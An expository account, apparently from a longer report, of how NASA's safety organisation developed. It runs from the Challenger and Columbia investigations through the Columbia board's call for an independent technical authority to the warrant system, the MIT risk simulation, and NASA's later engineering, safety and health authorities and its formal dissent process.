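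Other investigators examined the same accidents in the same years, which helps to separate the two explanations. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, which did not answer to NASA, went somewhat further than the Apollo board. It blamed overconfidence after years of successful tests in pure oxygen, and asked why NASA had let North American's problems become so serious before acting. But it said little about how NASA's structure or budget might have produced that overconfidence. In 1986 a House committee rejected the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication and blamed years of bad technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractor. This explanation also focused mainly on individuals. These comparisons suggest that independence alone did not give investigators a theory of organisations.

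The Columbia board also had the Rogers Commission's report to work from. NASA had changed managers and procedures after Challenger, but many of the same problems had come back, which made it harder to blame the Columbia accident on a few people's mistakes.

Independence still helped the new ideas get into the report, because the board could hire its own researchers and choose its own methods. A board bound by NASA's standard procedures might never have employed a sociologist. Three investigations are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

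Even the Columbia board's wider inquiry focused mainly on management. Brown argues that the board explained managers' decisions through history and culture but treated engineering as if it had no history or culture. His example is Crater, a formula from the 1960s that a Boeing engineer used to estimate the foam damage while Columbia was in orbit. By then Crater was a spreadsheet that gave precise-looking answers, and the engineer did not know its limits. The foam was 640 times larger than the debris for which the formula was valid.

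## What the Columbia board found and recommended in 2003

The Columbia investigators expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, because the Rogers Commission had told the agency to build one after the Challenger accident. The commission had criticised a "silent" safety program in which budget cuts had left the safety staff short of money, people, independence and authority. It recommended a headquarters safety office, separate from the programs, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Its head would report to the administrator.

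James Fletcher, then NASA's administrator, created the office in July 1986 and abolished the post of chief engineer in the process. The office soon began studying overtime, shortages of spare parts and problems seen in flight. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head never received direct authority over safety work, and safety staff across the agency still depended on programs and field centers for their money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding, which NASA never introduced.

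By 2003 the headquarters safety office set policy, gave advice and signed each shuttle's flight readiness certificate, while others ran the safety work. Programs bought safety services from the field centers, so their budgets affected how much safety work they could buy. The shuttle program manager, who was responsible for the vehicle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, that official ran a safety review for headquarters that covered their own work for the program.

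In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had proposed that NASA, its operating contractor and an independent safety body each hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so that the safety body could stop it. The Columbia board did not think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that someone outside the program needed the power to halt launch preparations.

### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

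The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal and broken off at launch. Foam insulation prevented the ice, but the foam broke off too. The design requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normal heating wore away. The shuttle's heat protection was designed to withstand only tiny impacts. Debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known this would happen, they would have struggled to clear the flight.

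NASA kept the requirement and continued flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined every known loss of foam from the bipod ramps, two thick pieces of hand-shaped foam near the struts that joined the front of the shuttle to the tank. The left ramp shed foam on at least seven flights, the first in June 1983 and the last on Columbia's final launch. After the 1983 loss, the program declared an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the shuttle's tiles, and the launch paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam.

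If someone outside the program had owned the no-debris requirement, repairing the tiles would not have been enough, because the tank would still have violated it. The owner could have demanded a new ramp, or tested how large a piece of foam the wing could survive and changed the requirement if the results justified it. NASA did not have a good estimate of what the wing could survive until the Columbia board ran such tests in 2003.

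An especially clear warning came in December 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis. The next day controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. The commander later said Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. One tile was missing, and re-entry might have burned through the skin there if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie underneath. NASA switched to a better material for the booster's nose and closed the case.

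The program's standards slipped further in 1992. In March it launched a shuttle before closing the previous foam anomaly, which it had never done before. After a shuttle lost foam from a ramp again in June, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted risk", while the office in charge of the tank said that losing foam was not a safety issue. The first label implied some danger, but over time people used the two almost interchangeably and came to think of foam as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights.

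In October 2002 the left ramp lost a piece about 12 inches long, which hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the program had after every other ramp loss it knew about, but a panel chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against it. The panel asked the tank's managers to find the cause and report back on December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. It later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. Delaying the November launch beyond early December would have kept the space station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss its target date for Node 2.

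At a review on October 31, the tank's managers argued that the next shuttle was safe to launch because foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. They also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office presented an estimate that the ramp had a 99 percent chance of not shedding foam again. Its calculation included the right ramp, where nobody had ever seen foam come off, and left out three known losses from the left one. It also counted flights without usable pictures as flights without losses.

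The Columbia board found that foam had come off the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good pictures of it, or about 10 percent. At that rate, there was a 19 percent chance of losing foam from the ramp at least once in the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. Using the safety office's figure, the chance was 2 percent.

The safe returns were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless. Before Columbia's final launch, the left ramp had shed foam on six known flights without killing anyone. If one in seven losses were fatal, six in a row would still be harmless about 40 percent of the time. "They knew they had a problem, but they lived with it," Robert Hotz, a former member of the Rogers Commission, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* after the accident.

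NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank managers' argument at the October review. The participants responded by changing the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and the launch went ahead.

A technical authority with the power to declare anomalies could have kept the next shuttle on the ground until someone explained the foam loss, but it might not have used that power. O'Connor worked outside the shuttle program and still went along with the decision to fly. An authority that depended on the program's engineers for its analysis might have done the same.

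### The requests for pictures of the wing

Photo analysts spotted the foam strike on January 17, 2003, the day after Columbia's launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of NASA's cameras gave a clear view of the impact. In the first of three requests for images, the analysts' chair asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to have the military photograph the wing in orbit.

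That afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers agreed that it was not a safety problem and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers analysed it over the weekend anyway, using Crater, the formula for small debris. The formula predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than a tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. But the foam was 400 times the size of the largest test piece, by the board's revised estimate.

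The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, met on January 21 and agreed that it needed pictures. But the program had not given the team the formal status that would have put it under the mission's managers, and the team had little direct contact with them. So its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, sent the request through his own engineering department, writing: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" A contractor's manager with employees on the team made a separate request by telephone.

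Hale and another manager then contacted the military, which began looking for suitable cameras on the morning of January 22. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, found out and asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

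According to notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham said there was no point in pursuing the pictures because nobody could do anything about any damage they showed. She also thought earlier pictures of this kind had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

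On January 21, Ham wrote to Dittemore that the rationale for flying she had heard in October "was lousy then and still is". But she was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, and the board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. If the October rationale was unsound, the program would have to delay the launch.

Safety officials had a chance to intervene. On January 22 a manager in the headquarters safety office called O'Connor and a safety official in Houston about getting pictures. The Houston official said he had heard the strike was within past experience, and O'Connor said he would leave the matter to the shuttle's managers.

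A technical authority would have owned the no-debris requirement, which the foam had violated, so it could have asked for the pictures itself without checking whether anyone had a requirement for them. It could also have shifted the burden of proof from the engineers to the managers. The engineers had to show that the wing was in danger before managers would order the pictures that might show it, but the board thought the managers should have had to prove that Columbia was safe.

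Even if NASA had found the damage, the crew might not have survived. The board described a rescue and a repair that might have brought them home, but managers had ruled out any such attempt without studying it.

### The organisations the board took as models

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered three options. It did not want to ground the shuttle permanently, and experts and published research had persuaded it that further changes to policies and procedures would have limited benefit. The remaining option was to change who controlled the shuttle's technical requirements, so the board looked at three organisations with good safety records.

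Naval Reactors, run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on US warships from design to disposal. By 2003 these reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The fleet operates them within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder to replace one who causes delays. The organisation records the reason for every technical requirement. Its leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to examine the question critically itself. The board took from Naval Reactors the idea that the people who own the technical requirements should also be responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that checks their work.

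The Navy began its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, in 1963, two months after the loss of the submarine Thresher. It limited how deep a submarine could dive until the submarine had passed a new independent certification. A SUBSAFE program manager who wants to relax a requirement needs the agreement of both the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. The board contrasted this with NASA, where managers could waive requirements more easily, and recommended giving an independent authority responsibility for all waivers to the shuttle's technical standards.

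The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit research company that checks rockets for the US Air Force. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its engineers follow a rocket from the first design requirements to a review after the flight. Before launch, they send the Air Force a formal letter stating that they have independently verified that the rocket is ready. The board wanted people with no stake in cost or schedule to do a similar check of launch readiness at NASA.

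The board acknowledged that these organisations differ from NASA in size, complexity and mission. One of several reasons to doubt how well the models fit is that the board chose three successful organisations and looked for what they had in common. It did not compare them with organisations that had an independent technical authority and still suffered accidents, or with safe organisations that had no such authority.

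The Navy also had more experience to learn from, with thousands of reactor-years, while the shuttles had flown 113 missions and spent about three years in orbit. The board described SUBSAFE's requirements as "achievable", but the shuttle had failed to meet its no-debris requirement since its first flight. A NASA authority as strict about waivers as the Navy might have had to ground the shuttle until engineers redesigned the tank.

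The figures for the Aerospace Corporation are also hard to interpret. The board credited the company's work with helping to keep the failure rate of the rockets it checked to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. But these were different rockets, so the checks may not explain much of the gap. The shuttle's failure rate was lower still, at 1.8 percent, or two losses in 113 flights. The company's main product is a letter to the Air Force office in charge of the program, so its record is better evidence for independent safety assurance than for giving an outsider power over waivers.

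Scholars such as Charles Perrow raised a broader objection, arguing that sufficiently complex technologies will eventually fail however well people manage them. They warned that extra safeguards can add complexity and create new ways to fail. The board accepted this warning but worried that people who thought accidents were inevitable would tolerate preventable risks.

### What the board recommended

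The board's central recommendation, R7.5-1, called for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" for the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* gave it at least eight functions, most of which addressed problems described elsewhere in the report.

| Function of the authority | What the board had found |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for the whole shuttle program | NASA's only guidance on analysing shuttle hazards was a list of available tools |
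| Be the only body that can grant waivers to those standards | The program controlled both the requirements and the waivers |
| Analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise | The problem database included only foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, and NASA had missed two ramp losses |
| Own the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards | Nobody updated the hazard report on debris after the October 2002 strike |
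| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | Since 2001 the program had required Boeing to analyse only individual subsystems |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | The program refused to declare one in October 2002 |
| Independently verify that a shuttle is ready to launch | The Houston safety official reviewed work that the same official had done for the program |
| Approve the program for recertifying the shuttle | NASA was considering flying the ageing shuttles well beyond 2010 |

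Recertification meant checking the shuttle again at every level, from its materials to the complete system, before flying it beyond 2010. R7.5-1 cites the recertification recommendation as R9.1-1, apparently by mistake, because its number is R9.2-1.

The board recommended that NASA headquarters fund the independent technical authority directly and that the authority have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. NASA's administrator would still control the authority's funding.

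Taking over the waivers alone would have been a large job. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and the program had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Reviewing one every working day would have taken the new authority about 13 years.

Under R7.5-1, the authority would "independently verify launch readiness", but the board did not explicitly give it a veto over launches or say what would happen if the program disagreed. In practice, sole power over waivers could have worked much like a veto, because a shuttle that broke a technical standard could not properly fly without a waiver. The board also left open whether the authority should be one person or a large office, and where in NASA it should sit. In an executive summary reprinted by the House Committee on Science,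 the board explained that it had described the attributes of a safer organisation but not a detailed design.

Two further recommendations dealt with existing offices. One of them, R7.5-2, would give the headquarters safety office funding independent of the shuttle program and direct authority over all the program's safety staff. The Rogers Commission had asked for something close to this 17 years earlier. The safety office would remain separate from the technical authority.

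In R7.5-3, the board recommended that the integration office, which was supposed to make sure the shuttle's parts worked safely together, cover the whole shuttle. The office covered every part except the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, and the orbiter's managers usually did not send anyone to its meetings. Foam came off the tank and hit the orbiter, so it was the sort of problem that could end up with no office responsible for it.

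NASA had to complete a detailed plan for carrying out these three recommendations (R9.1-1) before it could fly again, but it could carry them out later, reporting to Congress each year on its progress. The board sorted its recommendations partly by urgency. Most of those it wanted done before the next flight dealt with the physical cause of the accident, while it considered the organisational changes necessary for operating the shuttle safely in the longer term. NASA could also finish the plan without giving up any control over waivers.

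At the committee's hearing on September 4, 2003, Boehlert, who had suggested such a plan, was already worried that NASA was rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates. He said the agency had also been "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that did not seem to address any of the problems the board had found.

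## NASA's first independent technical authority, 2003–2005

NASA promised to carry out all the Columbia board's recommendations, but it took a year to name anyone to the technical authority. In March 2004, NASA published a plan for applying the board's report across the agency (NASA, 2004). The plan assigned the action on a technical authority to the safety office, although the board had wanted the authority to be separate from that office.

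According to NASA, Administrator Sean O'Keefe appointed Walter Cantrell as the agency's Independent Technical Authority on August 1, 2004. Cantrell was the retired admiral who had briefed the Columbia board on submarine safety. By 2005 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, held the authority.

### Authority by warrant

NASA set up its independent technical authority without creating a new department. Under its July 2005 policy, the administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, who chose proven experts and passed parts of it to them through written "technical warrants". Each warrant belonged to a named person rather than a post, and defined the system or subject it covered.

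Each systems warrant holder was responsible for a whole vehicle or a large part of one. The shuttle had three, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and the International Space Station had one. Discipline warrant holders each covered a technical field, such as system safety engineering, across the agency. Within their warrants, both kinds set the standards, approved or refused waivers, made sure engineers analysed hazards, and gave their position at flight readiness reviews. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who collected and analysed data for them.

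Warrant holders could not report to a program manager or take program money for this work. They and their agents charged their hours to an agency-wide pool. But the mission directorates, which ran the programs, had to provide the pool's resources, and a headquarters council approved the funds. A shuttle manager could not cut off a warrant holder's funding, though the manager's superiors had some influence over that money.

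The safety office remained responsible for checking that programs met the requirements. The scheme gave warrant holders the power over requirements and waivers that the board had recommended, but it was narrower than the board's recommendation in other ways. Warrant holders had the same authority as program managers only on questions of human safety. Their written duties did not expressly include deciding what counted as an anomaly, a decision the shuttle program had got wrong in October 2002.

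### A waiver request under the scheme

Suppose the slow fuel valve in the earlier invented example is part of a shuttle engine in 2005, and the project manager asks for a waiver. The request goes to the systems warrant holder for propulsion. This person may not be an expert on valves and consults the discipline warrant holders in the relevant fields. A trusted agent at the center responsible for the engine finds the test records from the nine earlier flights. If the records do not explain the delay, the warrant holder can ask for independent tests.

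The warrant holder may then approve the waiver for one flight, propose another solution or refuse. If the warrant holder refuses, the manager can take the disagreement to headquarters. The manager might also argue that a slow valve threatens the mission but not the crew, because the warrant holder does not have equal authority over questions that affect only the mission.

None of this happens unless somebody asks for a waiver. The shuttle program had become reluctant to ask for one because critics kept saying it had too many, according to seven members of an outside group that O'Keefe had set up to review NASA's preparations to fly again (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, 2005). They wrote that the managers of the external tank listed gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", reasoning that this would make waivers unnecessary.

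The seven members also described how the program changed the requirement that the tank shed no dangerous debris. When it became clear that the tank would keep shedding foam, the program added a limit of 1,500 foot-pounds (about 2,000 joules) on the energy of any impact. Tests then showed that the front edge of the wing could not reliably survive an impact of that energy.

A proposal to give the tank a permanent waiver caused controversy within the program. Other people proposed writing an "exception" into the main requirement so that the tank would not need a waiver. In June 2005, with the shuttle already on the launch pad, managers were still deciding how to record the problem. Crippen and colleagues did not know what had become of either proposal because the program's control board published no minutes. Their account of the dispute does not mention a warrant holder.

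The program's documents contained 11 definitions of "waiver", seven of "deviation" and five of "exception". Sole power over waivers would give the technical authority little control if managers could record the same shortfall as a deviation or an exception.

### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

NASA began setting up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, before the Columbia board had reported. Its experts do their own tests and analysis for programs, engineers and safety offices. NASA's management plan also called for the center to look for trends in engineering and safety data, lead or assist some accident investigations, and help with the agency's riskiest technical problems. It was to concentrate at first on the shuttle and the space station.

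The center cannot grant a waiver or stop a launch. If a warrant holder doubts a program's analysis, the center can provide a second one by people the program did not choose. In October 2002, nobody offered a sound second analysis to correct the headquarters safety office's faulty estimate of the risk from foam.

The program could also ignore the center. To prepare for the next flight, NASA developed more than 20 computer models of debris and often used the output of one as the input of another. For example, one model estimated how foam would break off, while others estimated its path, the force of its impact and the resulting damage. Errors multiply in such a chain, so if five estimates in a row were each too low by a factor of 1.5, the final one would be too low by a factor of 7.6.

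Ralph Roe, who led the center, formally asked for a pause so that experts could evaluate the models. According to Crippen and colleagues, the program ignored his request. The center and others later did limited reviews, but the center's review mainly checked whether each model's output could feed into the next, rather than how the uncertainties combined. Meanwhile, the managers responsible for the tank were modifying it to meet limits based on preliminary results.

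### The MIT risk analysis

NASA also asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help assess the new authority. The team included Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the work, which the authority's own program partly funded.

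The team treated safety as a problem of control. A thermostat can fail because it gets a false reading or because it cannot switch on the heating. Similarly, a safety official may lack information about a hazard or the power to act on it. The team first defined the danger that the authority was meant to prevent as poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident. It then listed what NASA needed to prevent this, including highly qualified experts to make safety decisions and a way to resolve technical disagreements.

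Next, the researchers mapped NASA's human spaceflight organisation and each part's safety responsibilities. They traced every requirement on their list to the people who had to carry it out. They found some jobs that NASA had given to nobody, and others where two offices might interfere with each other.

To find out how the authority might fail, they considered four kinds of failure:

- It approves something unsafe.
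- It blocks safe decisions, which holds up NASA's work and costs the authority support.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides correctly, but the decision has too little effect on how people design, build or operate the vehicle.

The team applied these to each part of the organisation and listed 250 risks. It sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that ordinary procedures could handle.

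The researchers then built a computer simulation to see how the risks might develop over time. It had nine linked parts. One represented the authority itself, including its workload, prestige and ability to recruit good people. The others covered:

- the level of risk
- money for safety
- the skills and numbers of safety staff
- the quality of safety work
- learning from incidents
- the ageing of the shuttles
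- the launch rate
- how successful managers thought the program was

Dulac and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly changing the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority remained effective for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed.

The authority's influence also rose quickly at first in the successful runs. Success then made safety look like a solved problem, and money moved to more urgent work. The authority lost some influence but eventually stabilised, and risk stayed low for a long time.

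In the failed runs, some combination of too little money, staff or support kept the authority from having a lasting effect. Once its influence had fallen far enough, accidents became frequent. NASA then spent more on safety, but the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use the money well. The safety staff were overwhelmed by problems and issued many waivers so that the shuttles could keep flying.

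Workload could make such a decline worse. When the number of incidents rose, warrant holders and their agents at first investigated faster. Beyond a certain point they cut corners, which made repairs less effective and so caused more incidents.

In the simulation, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast, which suggested that counting them would be a poor early warning. The number of open investigations gave an earlier signal. The team thought one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since people in an organisation know which jobs carry prestige.

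The researchers also identified a weakness in the warrant system. Warrant holders were protected from a program's budget and schedule pressures, but their trusted agents were not, because the agents also worked on the projects. In the valve example, the person who collects the test records might also be under pressure to get the engine ready on time.

The 75 percent figure depends on the starting assumptions and on how much the team varied them, so it does not mean that NASA's real authority had a 75 percent chance of success. Two hundred runs are enough to estimate the proportion to within a few percentage points, but more runs would not make the assumptions more accurate.

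Those assumptions came from NASA's plan for the authority, accident reports, interviews and the researchers' experience. The team checked that each part of the model behaved sensibly by itself, but NASA had no earlier technical authority of this kind to compare the whole model with. In an earlier version, the researchers represented the authority as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety officials, and that version unsurprisingly showed lower risk.

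The simulation also covered a much longer period than the shuttle had left. In one successful run, the first serious incident or accident occurred around month 850, about 71 years in, but the president had ordered NASA to retire the shuttles by 2010. The real scheme ended in 2006 because a new administrator preferred a different arrangement, and the paper does not include this possibility in its list of the main variables. The model was more useful for finding ways the authority could fail than for predicting whether it would last.

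### The Return to Flight Task Group

The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA was to carry out before the next flight. O'Keefe created the Return to Flight Task Group in July 2003 to judge independently whether the agency had done so. On June 28, 2005, the Task Group (2005) reported that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 of the 15.

The other three concerned the physical cause of the accident. NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, made the orbiter tough enough to withstand it, or developed a dependable way to repair the heat protection in orbit. The members reached their verdict on the repairs by a slim margin. They warned that the tank would always shed debris, perhaps in pieces large enough to do serious damage. They declined to say whether the next flight was safe, because they considered that judgment NASA's responsibility.

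The Return to Flight Task Group found that NASA had met the intent of the management recommendations. For the technical authority, this was easy to do, since the board had required only a detailed plan before the next flight. Because preparations had taken so long, the group also looked at what NASA had actually changed, and called the results "mixed". The authority's design matched what the board had wanted, but people inside NASA had resisted it from the start and still did. The group thought it would take time to see whether the new process could overcome that resistance.

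NASA openly rejected one part of the board's advice, that the safety offices at its field centers should report directly to headquarters. The group sympathised with NASA on this point.

Others noticed a gap between plans and practice. NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, recalled in *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* that by May 2005 it had found that some of the documents it reviewed were only plans. At a NASA conference on risk that year, Sharon Thomas, who worked on the space station program, said the agency's reorganisation had "no buy-in at the grassroots level", SpaceNews reported.

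The seven members who wrote the critical statement did not dispute the group's scores. According to the Return to Flight Task Group's slides, one of them, Dan Crippen, was due to present the recommendation to accept NASA's organisational plan at the group's public meeting in June. But the seven thought that judging the recommendations one at a time made NASA's effort look better than it was.

Much of their criticism concerned the schedule. Between January 2003 and July 2005, NASA set 15 successive dates for the flight. Most were only months away when NASA chose them, so engineers repeatedly picked solutions they could finish quickly. Several engineers said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttles would be grounded for two years.

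Crippen and colleagues also thought that managers adjusted their standards to fit the results. In February 2005 the program compared the impacts the orbiter could survive with those it might face, and in almost all cases the possible impacts were more than it could survive. This analysis combined several worst-case assumptions, so there was a reasonable case for also making a best estimate, and the program proposed one the next day.

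At a meeting in March, members of the group asked whether the tank would change when the final results arrived. They were told it would not: "we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank". In April, when a best estimate fell below the threshold for rating a risk as "remote", managers announced that the threshold was only a guideline.

Ice on the tank was a known hazard, but program managers did not treat it as potentially critical debris until Michael Griffin, who had become administrator that spring, personally intervened. He delayed the launch until July so that technicians could install a heater. The seven members believed that without his intervention, the shuttle might have flown with a danger that managers had identified but not acknowledged. The technical authority's warrant holders may have objected earlier, but the administrator still had to settle the matter.

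### The foam lost in July 2005

The shuttle Discovery launched on July 26, 2005. About two minutes into the flight, a large piece of foam broke off the external tank. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely two weeks later. NASA had removed the foam ramp that caused the Columbia accident, but this piece came from another ramp, which protected cables and pipes from the airflow.

The next day, shuttle managers announced that they would not launch another shuttle until they had dealt with the problem. NASA set up a special team to investigate what NASA OIG called "the continued problem of debris shedding". The next mission did not land until July 17, 2006 (NASA, 2007).

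The foam loss showed that the tank was still dangerous, as the Task Group had warned a month earlier, but not that the warrant system had failed. Warrant holders had taken over a vehicle with a 24-year-old debris problem, and engineers had done much of the work on the tank before NASA issued the authority's written policy. Refusing a waiver could not have fixed the foam. A strict authority could have kept the shuttle on the ground, but it might also have studied the remaining risk and reasonably accepted it for a test flight.

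Judging the authority fairly requires knowing who accepted that risk and on what evidence. If a warrant holder examined the debris models and approved an exception, the authority did its job, though perhaps badly. If program managers wrote the exception themselves, the program had kept control of the requirement that the Columbia board most wanted to take away from it.

The safe landing is no evidence that the authority worked, because the foam could have hit the orbiter. NASA responded better than it had after the foam loss of October 2002, when managers kept flying. But in 2005 new cameras had recorded the foam coming off, the public was watching, and everyone involved remembered Columbia, so managers might have stopped flying even without a technical authority.

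## Technical authority at NASA since 2006

Under NASA's warrant system, the chief engineer gave technical authority directly to chosen experts around the agency. In 2006 NASA began replacing the warrants with a system based in its field centers, which it wrote into its program management rules in 2007. Most of the authority then went to the center directors, who passed it on to senior engineers and safety officers on their staff. Opponents of a separate authority argued that it weakened line engineers' sense of responsibility, and the new system at least kept the authority closer to the people doing the work.

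### Three authorities

Under NASA's program management rules, the administrator delegates authority over engineering and safety to the associate administrator, the agency's top civil servant. The associate administrator delegates engineering authority to the chief engineer and safety authority to the chief of safety and mission assurance, and both officials then delegate their authority to the center directors. The administrator delegates authority over health and medicine directly to the chief health and medical officer.

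Each center director appoints an engineering director and a safety director, with headquarters' approval. Every program has a chief engineer and a chief safety officer, who work with the program manager day to day. They sit on the boards that control design changes, and they keep senior officials in their own field informed. Line engineers cannot hold technical authority, but they are expected to bring problems to the people who do.

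*Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, a NASA budget text from 2021, lists technical authority as a separate activity outside the programs. The activity covers the headquarters offices for engineering, safety and health, and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center.

Programs still have some influence over the people who check them. A program manager must agree to the appointment of the program's chief engineer, and so might block someone known for refusing waivers. Center directors are technical authorities, but they must also provide the people and facilities that keep projects on schedule. A director who backs an engineer's refusal may have to explain to headquarters why the center's biggest project is late. The center's management also signs the engineer's performance appraisal.

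In the earlier invented example of the slow fuel valve, suppose the project's own engineers had derived the 50-millisecond limit from a broader technical requirement. The project's chief engineer could approve the waiver, but only if an independent specialist in that technology agreed. The program manager would still have to accept any remaining risk to the crew, with the agreement of the safety authority and the astronauts.

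### How a disagreement reaches the administrator

A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. Complaining in a meeting does not count as a formal dissent. Under the 2007 rules, the person had to ask specifically for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved through the official process, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, and still must.

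If there is time, the two sides write a joint document stating the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency they can present the case orally and do the paperwork later. Management must record its decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level up to the administrator. Technical authorities are responsible for guiding dissents through these steps, according to NASA's staff briefing *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

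NASA requires a dissent to have a "clear and sound rationale", not just vague opposition. This keeps the process from filling up with grievances, but it could make dissent hard for an engineer whose concern is that nobody has the data. Under this rule, the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing would have had to dissent from the refusal to get them, on the grounds that they could not judge the damage without pictures.

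When a technical authority and a program manager disagree, they take the dispute up both chains of authority in parallel, one level at a time. In the meantime, the manager may "proceed at risk", as long as the next level up knows about it. For example, the manager of the rocket could keep assembling the engine with the slow valve inside. Proceeding at risk should not allow a launch, because the authorities must still agree before anyone accepts a safety risk. But by the time the dispute reached the administrator, removing the valve might mean taking the engine apart, which would make the refusal much more expensive.

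Under the 2007 rules, a program had to follow a technical authority's direction on the authority's own requirements, but could ask for a review at a higher level, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. In 2002, by contrast, shuttle program managers could waive requirements themselves.

### What became of recommendation R7.5-1

The Columbia board wanted one independent authority to perform at least eight functions for the shuttle. NASA's current program management rules cover all its spaceflight programs and divide most of those functions among several offices.

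| Function the board wanted | Current arrangement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Set technical standards | Each of the three authorities sets them in its own field | Kept, but divided |
| Be the only body that grants waivers to them | The organisation that set the standard decides, or delegates the decision while keeping it separate from program management | Mostly kept |
| Analyse trends and risks at every level | Headquarters offices assess performance and safety results; this is not a common duty of technical authorities | Changed |
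| Own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards | The safety authority sets the processes, and engineers working for the program do the detailed analysis | Changed |
| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | The program's engineering authority leads systems engineering, but the program manager answers for safety | Changed |
| Decide what is an anomaly | Not among the common duties of technical authorities | Dropped as a specific power |
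| Independently verify launch readiness | The heads of the three fields lead a safety review, but the head of the mission directorate approves launch readiness | Changed |
| Approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle | NASA retired the shuttles in 2011 | No longer needed |

NASA kept the core of the board's recommendation, which was the power over standards and waivers. It also went further than the board by extending the system from the shuttle to every spaceflight program.

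The separation from cost and schedule that the board wanted has survived less fully. A program's chief engineer is supposed to help the program balance "technical merit, cost, schedule, and safety". This may improve the engineering advice, since an engineer who ignores cost can always recommend another test. But it also means the person deciding on a waiver may already have spent months helping the manager find ways to meet the launch date.

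### The objections to launching STS-121

In June 2006, while NASA was still moving to the new system, its two most senior technical officials opposed a shuttle launch. Discovery was due to fly mission STS-121, the first since a shuttle's external tank had lost a large piece of foam in July 2005. NASA had removed the foam ramp that shed it, but smaller ramps remained over the metal brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank, to keep ice from forming there. NASA's own analysis put the danger from these "ice/frost ramps" in the category for events that were probable and would be catastrophic.

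At the flight readiness review, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor declared themselves "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway.

Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. In a joint statement, they said that foam might damage the shuttle but that they did not think it threatened the crew's safe return. The astronauts would inspect the heat protection in orbit, and if they found serious damage, they could stay on the space station until another shuttle could bring them home. In any case, Griffin had heard the arguments and made the decision himself, so nobody higher in NASA could have heard an appeal.

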